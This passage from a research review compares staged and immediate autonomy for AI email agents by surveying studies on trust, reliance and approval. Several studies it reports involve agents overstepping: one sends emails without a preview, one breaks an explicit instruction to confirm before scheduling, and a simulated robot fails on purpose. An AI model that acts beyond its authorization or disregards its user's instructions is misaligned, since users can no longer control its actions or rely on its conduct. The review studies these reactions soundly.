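The table also shows that correct advice raised trust more when the person had been wrong at first than when they already had the answer (1.9 points against 1.2). Bad advice lowered trust more when the person could have managed alone, but this difference was only marginally significant (5.0 against 4.2, p = .07). Adjusting trust this way is defensible if trust is a belief about whether the aid will help, since advice that only confirms what someone knows hasn't helped much, but it distorts the result if the aim is to learn how often the aid is right.

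The consequences of an error also mattered. Among people who started with the right answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if they abandoned it because of bad advice and by 3.7 if they ignored the advice, even though the advice was equally wrong in both cases. So Omar may indeed learn faster from a lost client than Ruth does from a bad draft. If she is like these participants, her trust will fall by about a quarter less after a mistake she catches than after one that does harm.

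### How accurate people's estimates become

After 40 rounds with Yang and colleagues' aid, users' average trust rating was 57 when the aid was 70 percent reliable, 74 at 80 percent and 82 at 90 percent. Users had evidently noticed the difference in reliability. The ratings measure trust rather than estimated accuracy, so a rating of 57 doesn't mean that users underestimated the aid's reliability by 13 points. Final ratings also varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of 26 points in the 70 percent group. People who were more inclined to trust machines in general gave higher final ratings, whatever the aid's reliability.

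*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) reports on 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. In each round, they chose between an automated pointer, which appeared at once and was right 70 percent of the time, and a human helper, who was always right but took five seconds. Their average estimates of the pointer's reliability ranged from 74 to 82 percent, depending on how much they could see about the data behind it.

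Despite this apparent mild overtrust, participants may have judged quite accurately what they had seen, which was a favourable sample. They saw the pointer succeed or fail only when they chose it, and they could avoid it when the data looked poor. Lebiere and colleagues built a computer simulation that closely matched the human choices, and in it the pointer was right 77 to 82 percent of the times the simulated user picked it.

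The highest ratings, 80 and 82 percent, came when people could see both how old the data was and how many sensors had contributed, two clues that together predicted every failure. In the simulation, users with both clues were right 81 percent of the times they avoided the pointer, compared with just under half for users with one clue. So the overall estimates were probably furthest from 70 percent when people best knew when to use the pointer. Similarly, if Ruth hands over only the emails she expects the agent to handle well, she will learn its reliability on those emails and overestimate it for the rest of her inbox.

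All three experiments also made errors easy to notice. Biswas and colleagues showed the correct answer after every round, Yang and colleagues told participants whether the final choice was right, and in Lebiere and colleagues' experiment the pointer vanished when it led someone to the wrong place. Email gives much weaker feedback. Ruth counts any error she misses as a success, so more experience makes her more confident in the wrong figure.

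The premise that users learn from experience how reliable a system is is therefore roughly right, provided they find out whether each output was correct. When they do, their trust moves in the right direction and they learn to tell good aids from bad ones, though somewhat slowly. Participants in the experiments saw whether each output was correct, but Ruth has to work that out for herself from the drafts.

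### Expectations that carry over from other tasks

Experience also affects what people expect in new situations. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or about 4 points higher in a simpler analysis. Once the researchers accounted for what people believed about the AI, its actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference.

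Biswas and colleagues call this irrational because a person who starts an unrelated task should judge the system afresh. That seems too strict. The participants used the same system throughout, and someone who knows little else about it can reasonably treat success at one task as weak evidence about another. Here the evidence was misleading, because the AI's accuracy ranged from 30 to 90 percent. The effect is modest, but how the agent handled meeting times will have partly shaped Ruth's expectations about price quotes.

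Users already differ somewhat in their trust before they see any results. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation gave starting estimates about 8 points higher. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly also started with more optimistic estimates. If Ruth and Omar differ in these ways, their trust may differ after two months for reasons unrelated to how each introduced the agent.

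### Whether early errors do lasting damage

Earlier studies disagree about whether an error harms trust more if it comes early or late. *How Can I Trust You?*, by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), suggests that the disagreement arises partly from how trust is measured. A questionnaire at the end of a session comes soon after a late error, so late errors look worse. Adding up trust ratings over the whole session makes early errors look worse, because more of the drop and recovery that follow them falls within the session.

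Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people each complete three simulator drives of about 15 minutes, and asked them eight times per drive to rate their trust in the car from 1 to 7. The drivers could watch videos while the car drove itself. In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, near the start for half the drivers and near the end for the rest. Trust fell by an average of 31 percent after an early failure and 35 percent after a late one, which is not a significant difference. Among drivers who experienced the failures early, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and it later recovered fully.

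This is limited evidence against the idea that early errors are especially harmful. With 20 drivers per group, the data are compatible with a gap of well over ten percentage points in either direction. The "early" failure also came in everyone's third drive, after half an hour of automated driving, so the experiment did not test a true first impression. The researchers did tell drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, which may have helped them start afresh.

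Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, found a slower and less complete recovery. In the experiment, 122 students took seven simulated drives and filled in a trust questionnaire after each. Trust rose over the first three drives, in which the car made no mistakes. In the fourth, the car met construction work in its lane. It steered around the hazard for one group, sounded an alert that gave the driver about six seconds to take over for the second, and failed to respond for the third. Trust dropped in the second and third groups. It rose again over three more faultless drives, but levelled off below its level before the error.

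The takeover request reduced trust about as much as the failure did, even though 98 percent of the drivers who got a request avoided a crash, compared with 38 percent of those whose car gave no warning. Mishler had expected a smaller drop after a request, and notes that other experiments found none. One possible reason is that the car gave no explanation, so drivers may have taken the request as a sign of failure. Ebinger and colleagues also cite earlier research in which failures damaged trust less when drivers had an explanation for them. This suggests an easier alternative to staging, in which Omar could read a short, specific account of what the agent gets wrong before he gives it full autonomy.

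Mishler also had half the students drive at night, to test whether an error reduces trust more when the task is easy, as earlier experiments with simple aids had reported. But the students didn't find the night drives any harder, so Mishler couldn't tell whether the difficulty of the task made a difference.

The two driving studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they measured recovery against different baselines. Ebinger and colleagues compared drivers with their own earlier ratings and had no group whose third drive was free of errors, while Mishler had an error-free group throughout. In the Beta(8, 2) example, a user who sees one failure followed by four successes returns to 80 percent, while a user who sees five successes reaches 87 percent. The first user has regained their original trust but still trusts the system less than the second, and both beliefs are correct.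 Mishler's drivers did not return even to their own earlier trust, so the example cannot explain the whole difference between the studies, but good calibration does require some loss of trust to remain after a real error.

The recovery results weaken but don't refute the claim that early errors under full autonomy do lasting damage to trust. Both experiments ended within a session or a short series of drives, and neither varied how much autonomy the system had. More importantly, participants had to keep using the car after it made errors, so they saw it drive well again. Omar can turn his agent off after the first lost client, and then he won't see any later successes that could restore his trust.

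Lebiere and colleagues' simulation gives some idea of what happens when users can turn away from a system. They added the same number of extra failures either throughout the session or only in its first third. When the failures came early, the simulated user chose the slow human helper in 49 percent of rounds instead of 40 percent (or 34 instead of 27 percent when it had both clues about the data). It made less use of the pointer, a helpful tool, for a while, but by the end its estimate of the pointer's reliability was no lower than in a simulation without extra failures. These are predictions from a model of human memory, and the researchers did not test them on people. The simulated user also had to finish every round, so it could not quit.

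In practice, the better argument for keeping early errors small is probably that large ones can drive users away or cost them money before trust recovers. An employer who requires staff to use an agent has less reason to worry about users leaving, but errors can still cost money.

### Errors when the system has more control

In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023) used an online simulation of a smart home to test whether the same error reduces trust more at a higher autonomy level. At the lowest level, the home only carried out commands. At the second, it offered information and suggestions, and at the third, it proposed actions and waited for a yes or no. At the highest level, it acted without asking or telling the user, who could not stop it. The errors were conflicts between the user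 and the home, such as the home turning off a light to save energy after the user had turned it on.

Halvachi and colleagues found that the effect of conflict on trust depended on the level of automation, and they conclude that conflicts damage trust more at higher levels. When conflicts were frequent, people trusted the fully automatic home less than the one that only followed commands, but there was no significant difference when conflicts were few or absent.

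The intermediate levels fit the conclusion less well. Trust was lowest in the home that offered suggestions, at 5.1 on the researchers' scale, compared with 5.8 for the fully automatic home and 6.4 for the one that asked for confirmation. When conflicts were frequent, trust did not differ significantly between the home that asked for confirmation and the fully automatic one. It is also unclear what a conflict would be at the lowest level, where the home makes no decisions. Of 324 responses, 128 passed the checks for careless or duplicate answers, which left about eight people in each of the sixteen conditions.

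The study tentatively supports the idea that an error reduces trust more when the user cannot stop the system. Omar, unlike the user of the fully automatic home, can change his agent's settings or switch it off. Halvachi and colleagues measured trust only once, after two short scenarios, so their results do not show how long the loss of trust lasts.

### From trust to reliance

Changes in trust matter mainly because they change what people do. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, among people equally confident in themselves, each 10-point rise in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was associated with about 21 percent higher odds of letting it answer. A 10-point rise in self-confidence was associated with about 14 percent lower odds. Two users with the same accurate beliefs about an agent could therefore delegate quite differently if one is more confident of doing the job well.

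Ebinger and colleagues also found that trust and behaviour changed together. Average trust fell from 5.7 out of 7 in an easy first drive to 3.8 in a second drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and a threatened loss of pay. Drivers took control an average of 3.3 times in the second drive, up from 1.3, and spent 27 percent of the time looking at their videos, down from 42 percent. Everyone did the easy drive first, so the order could have contributed to these changes, though the researchers point out that trust normally rises with practice.

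*Adjust for Trust* links high trust to over-reliance on an AI assistant and low trust to under-reliance. Twenty doctors each made 30 diagnoses with help from a simulated assistant that was right 71 percent of the time, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after every case. When they initially disagreed with the assistant, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 percent otherwise. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. Laypeople answering science questions showed the same pattern. Over-reliance was highest at trust ratings of 9 and 10, and under-reliance was highest at ratings below 5.

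The analysis pools cases from different people, so some of the pattern may reflect doctors who are by temperament both more trusting and more deferential. It does not prove that raising a given doctor's trust would make that doctor accept more errors. Still, the practical risk for Ruth is that the agent earns its promotion after a run of good drafts, when her trust is likely to be highest and, if she resembles these doctors, she is most likely to let a bad draft through.

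## How users respond to partial and full autonomy

Ruth may react quite differently to each of her agent's three levels of autonomy, whatever order they come in. Several experiments compare levels like these, but no agent in them gained freedom by doing well. The experiments therefore show what each level is like to use, but not how moving up through the levels affects trust.

### Whether taking part makes trust more accurate

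*Plan-Then-Execute* tested whether taking part in an agent's work makes users' trust more accurate. The study had 248 participants and used an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model. The agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, from setting an alarm to paying off a credit card. For each task, it wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. One group of participants left both stages to the agent. A second group could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each action, and a fourth could do both. After each stage, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone said yes to a good plan or result, or no to a bad one.

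Taking part made no significant difference to calibration overall. In every group, participants judged about 50 percent of plans and 65 percent of results correctly. Anyone who trusted every plan would also have scored about 50 percent on plans, because three of the six original plans had flaws. Most participants came close to trusting every plan. Depending on the group and the task, 75 to 97 percent correctly judged a good plan, but only 3 to 27 percent a flawed one.

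The test for plans was strict. The plan for the credit card payment was flawed, but the agent working alone still completed the payment correctly 78 percent of the time, so many people who trusted the plan were right about the outcome.

A currency exchange gives better evidence. The exchange required two transactions, but the agent's plan put both in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left out a transaction unless somebody fixed the plan. Of the people who let the agent run, 52 percent trusted the result, as did 56 percent of those who could check each action but not edit the plan. Someone who checks each action can tell whether it is right, but may not notice that another is missing. Ruth could similarly overlook that a well-written reply ignores a client's second question.

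Participants' changes sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. People who could edit plans completed the currency exchange in 10 to 13 percent of attempts, while nobody else completed it. But their edits also spoiled a good plan for the alarm, lowering the success rate from about 92 to 79 percent. Checking actions helped most with a trip to Japan, for which the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary, and raised the success rate from about 5 percent to just over 20. Across all six tasks, the four groups succeeded 47 to 56 percent of the time, which is not a significant difference.

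Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people were less confident about whichever stage they took part in. Their judgement did not improve as their confidence fell, although lower confidence can be healthy when an agent makes mistakes. Current agents make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform. But plausible mistakes may be just as hard to notice when they are rarer.

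People also overlook errors that affect their own privacy. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, 450 people had an agent speak for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, they listed facts about themselves that they wanted to keep from the others. For a third of participants, the agent had access to those facts and put at least one into a message. Among those who approved every message, 62 percent noticed the leak, compared with 68 percent when the agent stopped only at a suspected leak and 58 percent when people could only watch.

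The researchers conclude that stopping only at risky moments helps people spot leaks, since 68 percent of people in that group did so, compared with 62 percent of those who approved every message. But each group had 50 people, so the difference is only three people and could easily be chance. The more telling result is that over a third of those who approved every message missed a leak, even though the interface flagged suspected leaks in all conditions.

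### Asking every time, sometimes or never

The group-chat agents differed more clearly in how much control people felt they had. People whose agent handed back control when it detected a possible leak scored about half a point higher on both this measure and trust than people who approved every message. The benefit appeared mainly among people whose agent could see their private facts. Trust, privacy concern and willingness to use the agent did not differ significantly between people whose agent had full autonomy and people who approved every message.

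It seems odd that people felt more in control when they made fewer decisions. The researchers suggest that constantly having to give approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them, though they don't report measuring fatigue. Another possible explanation is that users get some evidence that an agent can recognize a sensitive message when they see it stop at one.

This feeling of control was partly mistaken. The leak detector missed about 16 percent of disclosures. Someone who approves every message can still catch these, but an agent that asks only about detected risks sends them without approval. The higher trust was therefore not necessarily better calibrated. People who experienced a missed warning reported less trust, which is a change in the right direction.

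*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) also found that people liked a middle arrangement best. The prototype recognized medicine containers and logged what a person had taken. In one condition it asked for confirmation before each entry, and in another it made the entry and offered an undo button. In the fully automatic condition, it started the recognition itself and offered neither confirmation nor undo. Participants tried all three with empty or placebo containers. The ratings below are out of 5 and come from the 27 people who answered all the relevant questions. The rankings come from 32 people.

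| | Confirm first | Undo afterwards | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

The differences in trust are small, and only the one between the undo and fully automatic versions is significant. The loss of control is clearer, since the fully automatic version scored significantly lower on control than both others. Recognition worked the same way in every version, so full automation saved people some effort but didn't make the log more accurate. The comparison by You and Zhou can't show whether people minded losing the undo button or losing the choice of when to start. People found the undo version more interruptive than the fully automatic one but still preferred it.

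These averages conceal large differences between people. Of 11 older adults whom You and Zhou interviewed, five preferred full automation. Some of them had trouble remembering steps or pressing small buttons, so each confirmation added work. Three wanted to confirm every entry, mainly because they worried about where their data went. Eleven interviews can't establish how common these views are, but they show that a safeguard one person wants can make the system harder for another to use.

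People also leave many of an agent's questions unanswered. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024), 50 people played a computer game in which they sorted office deliveries with a robot. The robot either had one of four fixed autonomy levels or changed its level with the situation. At the second-lowest level, the robot asked what to do when it ran out of work or noticed something more urgent, and players reacted to only 27 percent of its questions. Some said they had missed messages because they were busy. Players whose robot suggested an action and waited for approval wanted it to do simple jobs without asking. Most players with the fully autonomous robot wanted it to be more accurate, because it sometimes brought the wrong label.

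The adaptive robot brought a label if it was confident about the colour and asked if it was not. Its teams had the highest average score, 220 points, compared with 211 for the most autonomous robot and 197 to 206 for the other three. None of these differences is significant, and with ten people per version, the experiment could have detected only a large one. Teams did accept significantly more deliveries with the adaptive and most autonomous robots, which answered the door without being told. Players also rated the adaptive robot the most intelligent. The experiment supports adaptive autonomy as a workable way to share a job, but it did not measure trust, so it does not show whether adaptive autonomy helps calibrate it.

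### Regret over unapproved actions

An agent can do a job well and still upset its user by doing it without asking. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports this among 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw to find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a two-day schedule and check which file to submit for an assignment. The version they used sent emails and wrote files without first showing them to the students.

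On a five-point scale, students trusted the agent less with the email (3.10 on average) than with the other tasks (3.80 to 3.95). They also had a stronger wish to approve its actions for the email (4.65) than for any other task (2.85 at most). All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorized, even if it made no error. One student who had told the agent to send the email still expected it to stop first, in case some detail needed adding or removing.

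Part of the drop in trust may be due to the quality of the email, which the students rated the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70, while the others scored 4.30 or more. The order of the tasks may also have contributed, since it was the same for everyone. Poor quality is a weaker explanation for why students wanted to approve the email, because their complaints were consistently about sending it.

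Pochampally and colleagues argue that irreversibility and visibility to other people matter more than high stakes alone. Their evidence is that the submission check, which they considered the highest-stakes task, did not provoke the same reaction. But the agent only identified the file, so the students still decided whether to submit it. The comparison shows that people accept advice on an important matter more readily than an unapproved action on a less important one. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which property of the email made the difference.

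Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, kept the outcomes correct and varied whether the agent respected its user's wishes. They had 30 people read logs of simulated weeks and rate their trust from 1 to 5. In one log, the user tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding study sessions to the calendar, and repeats this on the third day. On the fourth day, the agent adds a session without asking. The slot is free and nothing goes wrong. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting such wishes to breaching them, and rose by an average of 1.27 when the order was reversed. One participant explained that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested."

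This was a strong provocation because the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction. Omar's agent has permission to act, so he has less reason to feel that it has overstepped. Oh and colleagues' participants were also reading about somebody else's calendar and might react differently to changes in their own. The students were in a situation closer to Omar's, since they had asked for the email but still regretted not getting a preview.

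A fall in trust after an unapproved action may be well calibrated. If trust is the belief that the agent will do what its user needs, and Omar needs it to check with him before it writes to a client, then an agent that doesn't check is less trustworthy, even if it writes well. His loss of trust would look like a mistake under a calibration score based only on whether the emails were correct.

### Why higher autonomy raises trust in some studies and lowers it in others

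Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, found that trust rose with autonomy. They had 24 people steer a robot arm to a series of targets. A computer blended each person's movements with its own, and its share of control was 0, 40 or 80 percent. The researchers deliberately made the computer's movements faster than an expert's quickest attempts. They fitted this equation to the time taken per movement, in seconds:

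time = −0.28 + 0.54D − 0.08γ − 0.18γD

Here γ is the computer's share of control, from 0 to 1, and D is the difficulty of the movement, which is greater for distant or small targets. For the hardest targets, with D at 4.62, the equation gives a time of about 2.2 seconds with no help and 1.5 seconds with 80 percent help. For the easiest, with D at 2.79, the time falls from about 1.2 to 0.8 seconds. People also reported less mental effort when the computer had more control.

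This seems to contradict the medication study, where the fully automatic version scored lowest. The experiments differ in what people gained from more autonomy and what they gave up for it.

| Study | Effect of more autonomy on results | What people gave up at the highest level | Trust at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Faster movements | Most, but not all, of the steering | Highest |
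| You and Zhou | Fewer steps, same recognition | Confirmation, undo and the choice of when to start | Lowest, but significantly so only compared with undo |
| *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* | Same agent, no need to approve messages | Any chance to stop a message | No significant difference from approving everything |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | No significant overall change in accuracy | The chance to correct plans and actions | No significant difference |

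Autonomy may raise trust when people can see that it improves the result, and lower trust when they lose control over something important, though none of these experiments tested this directly. The results for the robot arm and the medication log fit this interpretation. So do the students' reactions to the email, because sending it without a preview gave them no visible benefit and took away their last chance to change it.

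Other results fit less well. The fully autonomous group-chat agent could reveal private facts while its user watched, yet people trusted it about as much as an agent that needed approval for everything. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who let the agent make a credit card payment unsupervised reported no less trust than people who supervised the payment. Perhaps they worried less because no real money was at stake, although the students objected to sending email without approval even when it went to a test account. Speed can't fully explain trust in the robot arm either. At 80 percent autonomy, trust tended to be lower for the harder targets, where the computer saved the most time. Pan and colleagues suggest that people may be less comfortable giving up control of complex movements.

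Part of the conflict may come from the questionnaires. Pan and colleagues asked only whether the robot was reliable and capable. The trust score used by You and Zhou also covered whether people knew when to rely on the system. Pochampally and colleagues point to an older distinction between trust in someone's ability and trust in their integrity. For an agent, integrity would include respecting the limits of its authority. Omar could be confident that his agent writes good emails and still doubt that it will ask before it sends a risky one. A single trust rating doesn't separate these beliefs, and more autonomy could easily raise trust in an agent's ability while lowering trust in its integrity.

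An experiment could test the interpretation by independently varying how much the agent's autonomy improves the result and whether the user can reverse what it does. Pochampally and colleagues propose a similar design that would separate reversibility from visibility to other people while keeping the stakes constant.

### Setting autonomy by task and risk

The alternative to extending autonomy over time is to set it by risk from the start. For example, Omar lets his agent file newsletters freely but reviews its price quotes. You and Zhou's proposed scheme bases the level of autonomy on how routine an action is and how much harm an error would do. The table applies this scheme to Omar's inbox.

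| | An error does little harm | An error does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Routine action | Act and report it, as with filing a newsletter | Act, but allow an immediate undo or review, as with moving a client meeting |
| Rare action | Act, then explain or offer a review, as with setting up a new folder | Ask first, as with quoting a price to a new client |

Email is difficult to undo because the recipient may already have read it. A delay of a few minutes before sending would give Omar a chance to cancel a message, provided he looks at the queue.

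Pochampally and colleagues suggest phone-style permissions for each type of action. An agent might always ask before sending, never ask before searching, and ask once before writing a file and then remember the answer. One rule for all sending would be too blunt for Ruth, who is happy for meeting confirmations to go out without her approval. She could add rules about topics and recipients, but Pochampally and colleagues warn that people who face too many settings may fall back on ones that are much too loose or too strict.

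The agent can also adjust its level as it works. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* bases this on five criteria:

- how confident the agent is that it can do the job;
- what happens if it fails;
- how well it understands what the person is trying to do;
- whether the agent or the person is better at the job;
- whether its proposal would require the person to change what they are doing.

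The last criterion matters because players often resented requests to change their own plans, especially when they were already about to do what was suggested. But under rules like these, the user relies on the agent to judge when to ask, and that judgement can fail, as the group-chat leak detector did.

Timing also affects whether users welcome the agent's help. In Oh and colleagues' study, participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work in only 27 percent of cases, but accepted overnight help in 98 percent, even when it needed correcting in the morning. Ruth may therefore mind a batch of drafts at nine o'clock less than the same drafts spread over the day, though batching only works for messages that can wait.

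Setting autonomy by risk rather than extending it over time makes the agent useful for low-risk work immediately. It also keeps the check on price quotes in place, whereas Ruth's last step removes it once the agent has a good general record. But somebody has to know the risks in advance, and fixed settings don't change with the agent's performance. Even if Omar's agent proves excellent at quoting prices, he will keep approving every quote until he changes the rule.

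Like the people who used the automated pointer, he learns from a selective sample. If the messages he reviews are harder than average, he may underestimate the agent's overall reliability. That matters less if he knows how well it handles prices and errors elsewhere do little harm. None of these experiments compared risk-based settings with staged autonomy, so they don't show which gives users a more accurate view of an agent's reliability.

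Omar could combine the two methods by setting the starting level for each kind of action according to its risk, then raising it only where the agent has built a good record, much as the Digital Apprentice does for separate skills. Interviews by You and Zhou suggest that he should also be free to start at a higher level if he finds frequent confirmations a burden.

Any later increase in the agent's autonomy needs the user's consent as well as a good record. If a manager gives the agent more autonomy without telling staff, they may see it as going against their wishes the first time it sends a client a message without their approval.

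## Tests of introducing a system in stages

Nobody appears to have published a test of staging in which only users' permissions differ, whether with AI agents, robots or automated cars. Each existing experiment tests part of the question.

### What a decisive trial would look like

Suppose researchers recruit 200 office workers and randomly assign each one to start as Ruth did or as Omar did. Everyone works through the same 400 emails in the same order over four weeks. The agent gets no updates and doesn't learn from corrections, and the researchers know in advance which of its replies are wrong. If a wrong reply goes out, a script that is the same for every worker determines whether the client complains.

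In the staged group, the agent needs approval for every reply in the first week, only for risky replies in the second, and for none after that. In the other group, it works without approval from the first day. The staged agent gains freedom on fixed dates, so overlooked errors can't make this happen sooner.

After four weeks, both groups have used the agent with full autonomy for at least two weeks. Everyone then judges the same new set of replies and can reject any of them, and the researchers calculate each group's rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. Some of the replies should come from a type of work that the agent does badly, to test whether people trust it less there. Repeating the test two months later would show whether any advantage lasts.

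The researchers should also record how many minutes people spend approving, checking and repairing the agent's work. They must keep people who give up on the agent in the analysis, because if the most disappointed members of the immediate group drop out, the rest will make immediate autonomy look better than it was.

If over-reliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between people, the trial needs about 100 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference, or about 25 per group for a 20-point difference.

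A third group would be useful, in which the agent runs freely from the start but users must read every reply soon after it goes out. If their trust ends up as well calibrated as the staged group's, the benefit comes from reading the replies and not from holding back permission, so Omar could get the same benefit by reading through his sent folder.

### Starting low and starting small

One experiment did vary the order in which people experienced low and high autonomy. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) had 24 people steer a robot arm along a curve while tapping a rhythm. A computer blended its movements with theirs, as in the same researchers' experiment with targets. Half the participants began with the computer's share of control at 0 and 20 percent, then moved up to 60 and 80 percent. The other half did the high levels first.

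People trusted the robot more and found the work less demanding at the high levels of autonomy, and the order of the levels had no detectable effect on any measure. But with 12 people per order, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of roughly 1.2 standard deviations. Everyone had also practised beforehand with no help and with a medium level of help, so nobody began high autonomy without prior practice. And because the computer always had the correct path, there was little room for people to trust it too much. The result is slight evidence against a strong effect of order on trust within an hour, but it doesn't show whether order affects calibration.

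Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, varied the order of a robot's tasks. The robot cleared three bottles, a can and a glass from a table, and for each object a person could either let it proceed or step in. One version of the robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last, and the other cleared the glass first. In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos of the robot, and another 20 people worked with a real one.

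People whose robot started with the bottles stepped in less often when it reached for the glass, 31 percent less online and 71 percent less with the real robot. Their teams also scored significantly higher. Average trust over the session didn't differ significantly between the two versions. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so a robot that managed the glass at the start gained a lot of trust.

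Their model of the person's decision shows why an easy start could help. The probability of letting the robot go ahead is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust. In an invented example, clearing a glass earns 3 points and breaking it loses 9. If b rises from 70 to 90 percent, the chance that the person lets the robot take the glass rises from 35 to 86 percent. For a bottle that earns or loses 1 point, the same rise in b raises the chance only from 60 to 69 percent. Trust matters most for the risky object, so it makes sense for a competent robot to earn trust on safe objects.

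The robot in these experiments never failed, so every intervention was unnecessary. Starting small therefore reduced under-reliance, but the experiments could not have revealed over-reliance. The groups also had unequal experience when the robot reached for the glass, because one had already watched it handle four other objects and the other had seen nothing. A fairer test would have given both groups another glass at the end.

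In Chen and colleagues' model, a robot that drops the glass 90 percent of the time should start with the glass, while people are still likely to step in. When they let the simulated robot fail on purpose, its best plan with a trusting person was to fail with the bottles first, so that the person would take over the glass. This plan lost an average of 1.36 points, compared with 1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. An easy start that leads people to leave a good robot alone could therefore have the same effect with a bad one. If Ruth's agent handles meeting confirmations well but price quotes badly, starting with confirmations would prepare her poorly for the quotes.

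### Preparation before full automation

If staging helps mainly as a gentle introduction, some training might have the same effect. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) tested this in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, with 84 people in four groups. One group went straight to the driving simulator. The others first spent about an hour learning how the car worked and when they would need to take over, either from a video or in virtual reality with a game controller or a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone then completed three blocks of driving, each with one urgent and one less urgent request to take over.

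After the first block, people who had trained in virtual reality trusted the car more than people with no training, whose average rating was 3.7. By the end of the third block, the untrained group had reached 5.2 and the groups no longer differed significantly. Untrained drivers were also slower to take control at the first urgent request, needing 4.6 seconds compared with 2.8 seconds for those who had practised with a wheel and pedals, but this difference was gone at the next request.

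These groups were too small to prove that trust became equal. In the last block, the video group rated the car 0.2 points higher than the untrained group, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Ebnali and colleagues measured how much people trusted the car, but not whether that trust was accurate. The trained groups did know more about the car. Those who used virtual reality scored 63 to 66 percent on a knowledge test before driving, while the untrained group scored 32 percent.

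Training whose benefit disappears after one takeover can still be worthwhile if the first takeover is the dangerous one. But the training took an hour, and 43 percent of the people who trained with the wheel and pedals reported moderate or severe disorientation. The study also tested training rather than staged autonomy, since the car had the same autonomy in all four groups.

Medicine has a closer parallel, because people with diabetes start automated insulin pumps either in stages or immediately. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues (2020) moved 30 children and adolescents from injections to such a pump in ten days: two of assessment, five of training and three using the pump in manual mode. All 30 then completed 84 days in automatic mode. *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System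 in Asian Patients* describes a pump that needs at least 48 hours in manual mode before automatic mode. This manual stage has no standard length, and the researchers chose a week.

Other doctors prefer to skip a long manual stage. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet Type 1 diabetes study shows gains in 3 months* reports on a 188-person trial of switching directly from injections to an automated pump. After three months, users' blood sugar was in the target range 65 percent of the time, up from 39 percent. One investigator took the result as encouragement to switch patients directly.

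Staged and direct starts both evidently work well enough for people to use the insulin pumps. The results don't show which is better, because the studies used different pumps and patients, and none compared the two starts. The studies also mainly measured blood sugar, not trust. Clinics that already choose how long the manual stage lasts could randomize its length and ask patients how reliable they think the pump is, which would come quite close to a trial of how the two starts affect trust.

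### Trust that grows without staging

Cheng and colleagues point to the development of self-driving cars as a model for giving agents more autonomy in steps. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), a study of drivers' first contact with cars that drive themselves under limited conditions, similarly recommends releasing a car with narrow limits and widening them over time, because an early release lets people try the car sooner and first contact had a positive effect on their trust. This is a reasonable argument for an early release, but it doesn't show that people judge a car more accurately if its first version does less. Trust can also grow when a system has its full powers from the start.

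Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, had 49 people drive the same simulated commute on five consecutive days. From the first day, the car drove itself on the main road for about 20 of the 30 minutes. Trust began at 5.4 out of 7 and generally rose through the week. On the fourth day, bad weather forced an emergency handover with ten seconds' notice, but trust didn't fall, and it was highest on the fifth day.

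Over the same week, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from about a third to less than a fifth. The car had given notice before it handed back control, as the researchers had said it would, so the drop may not show growing over-reliance. Drivers also got better at taking over. On average, they drifted into the next lane on the first day but stayed in their own on the last two. No group was introduced to the system in stages, so the study can't show whether a slower start would have kept drivers' eyes on the road for longer.

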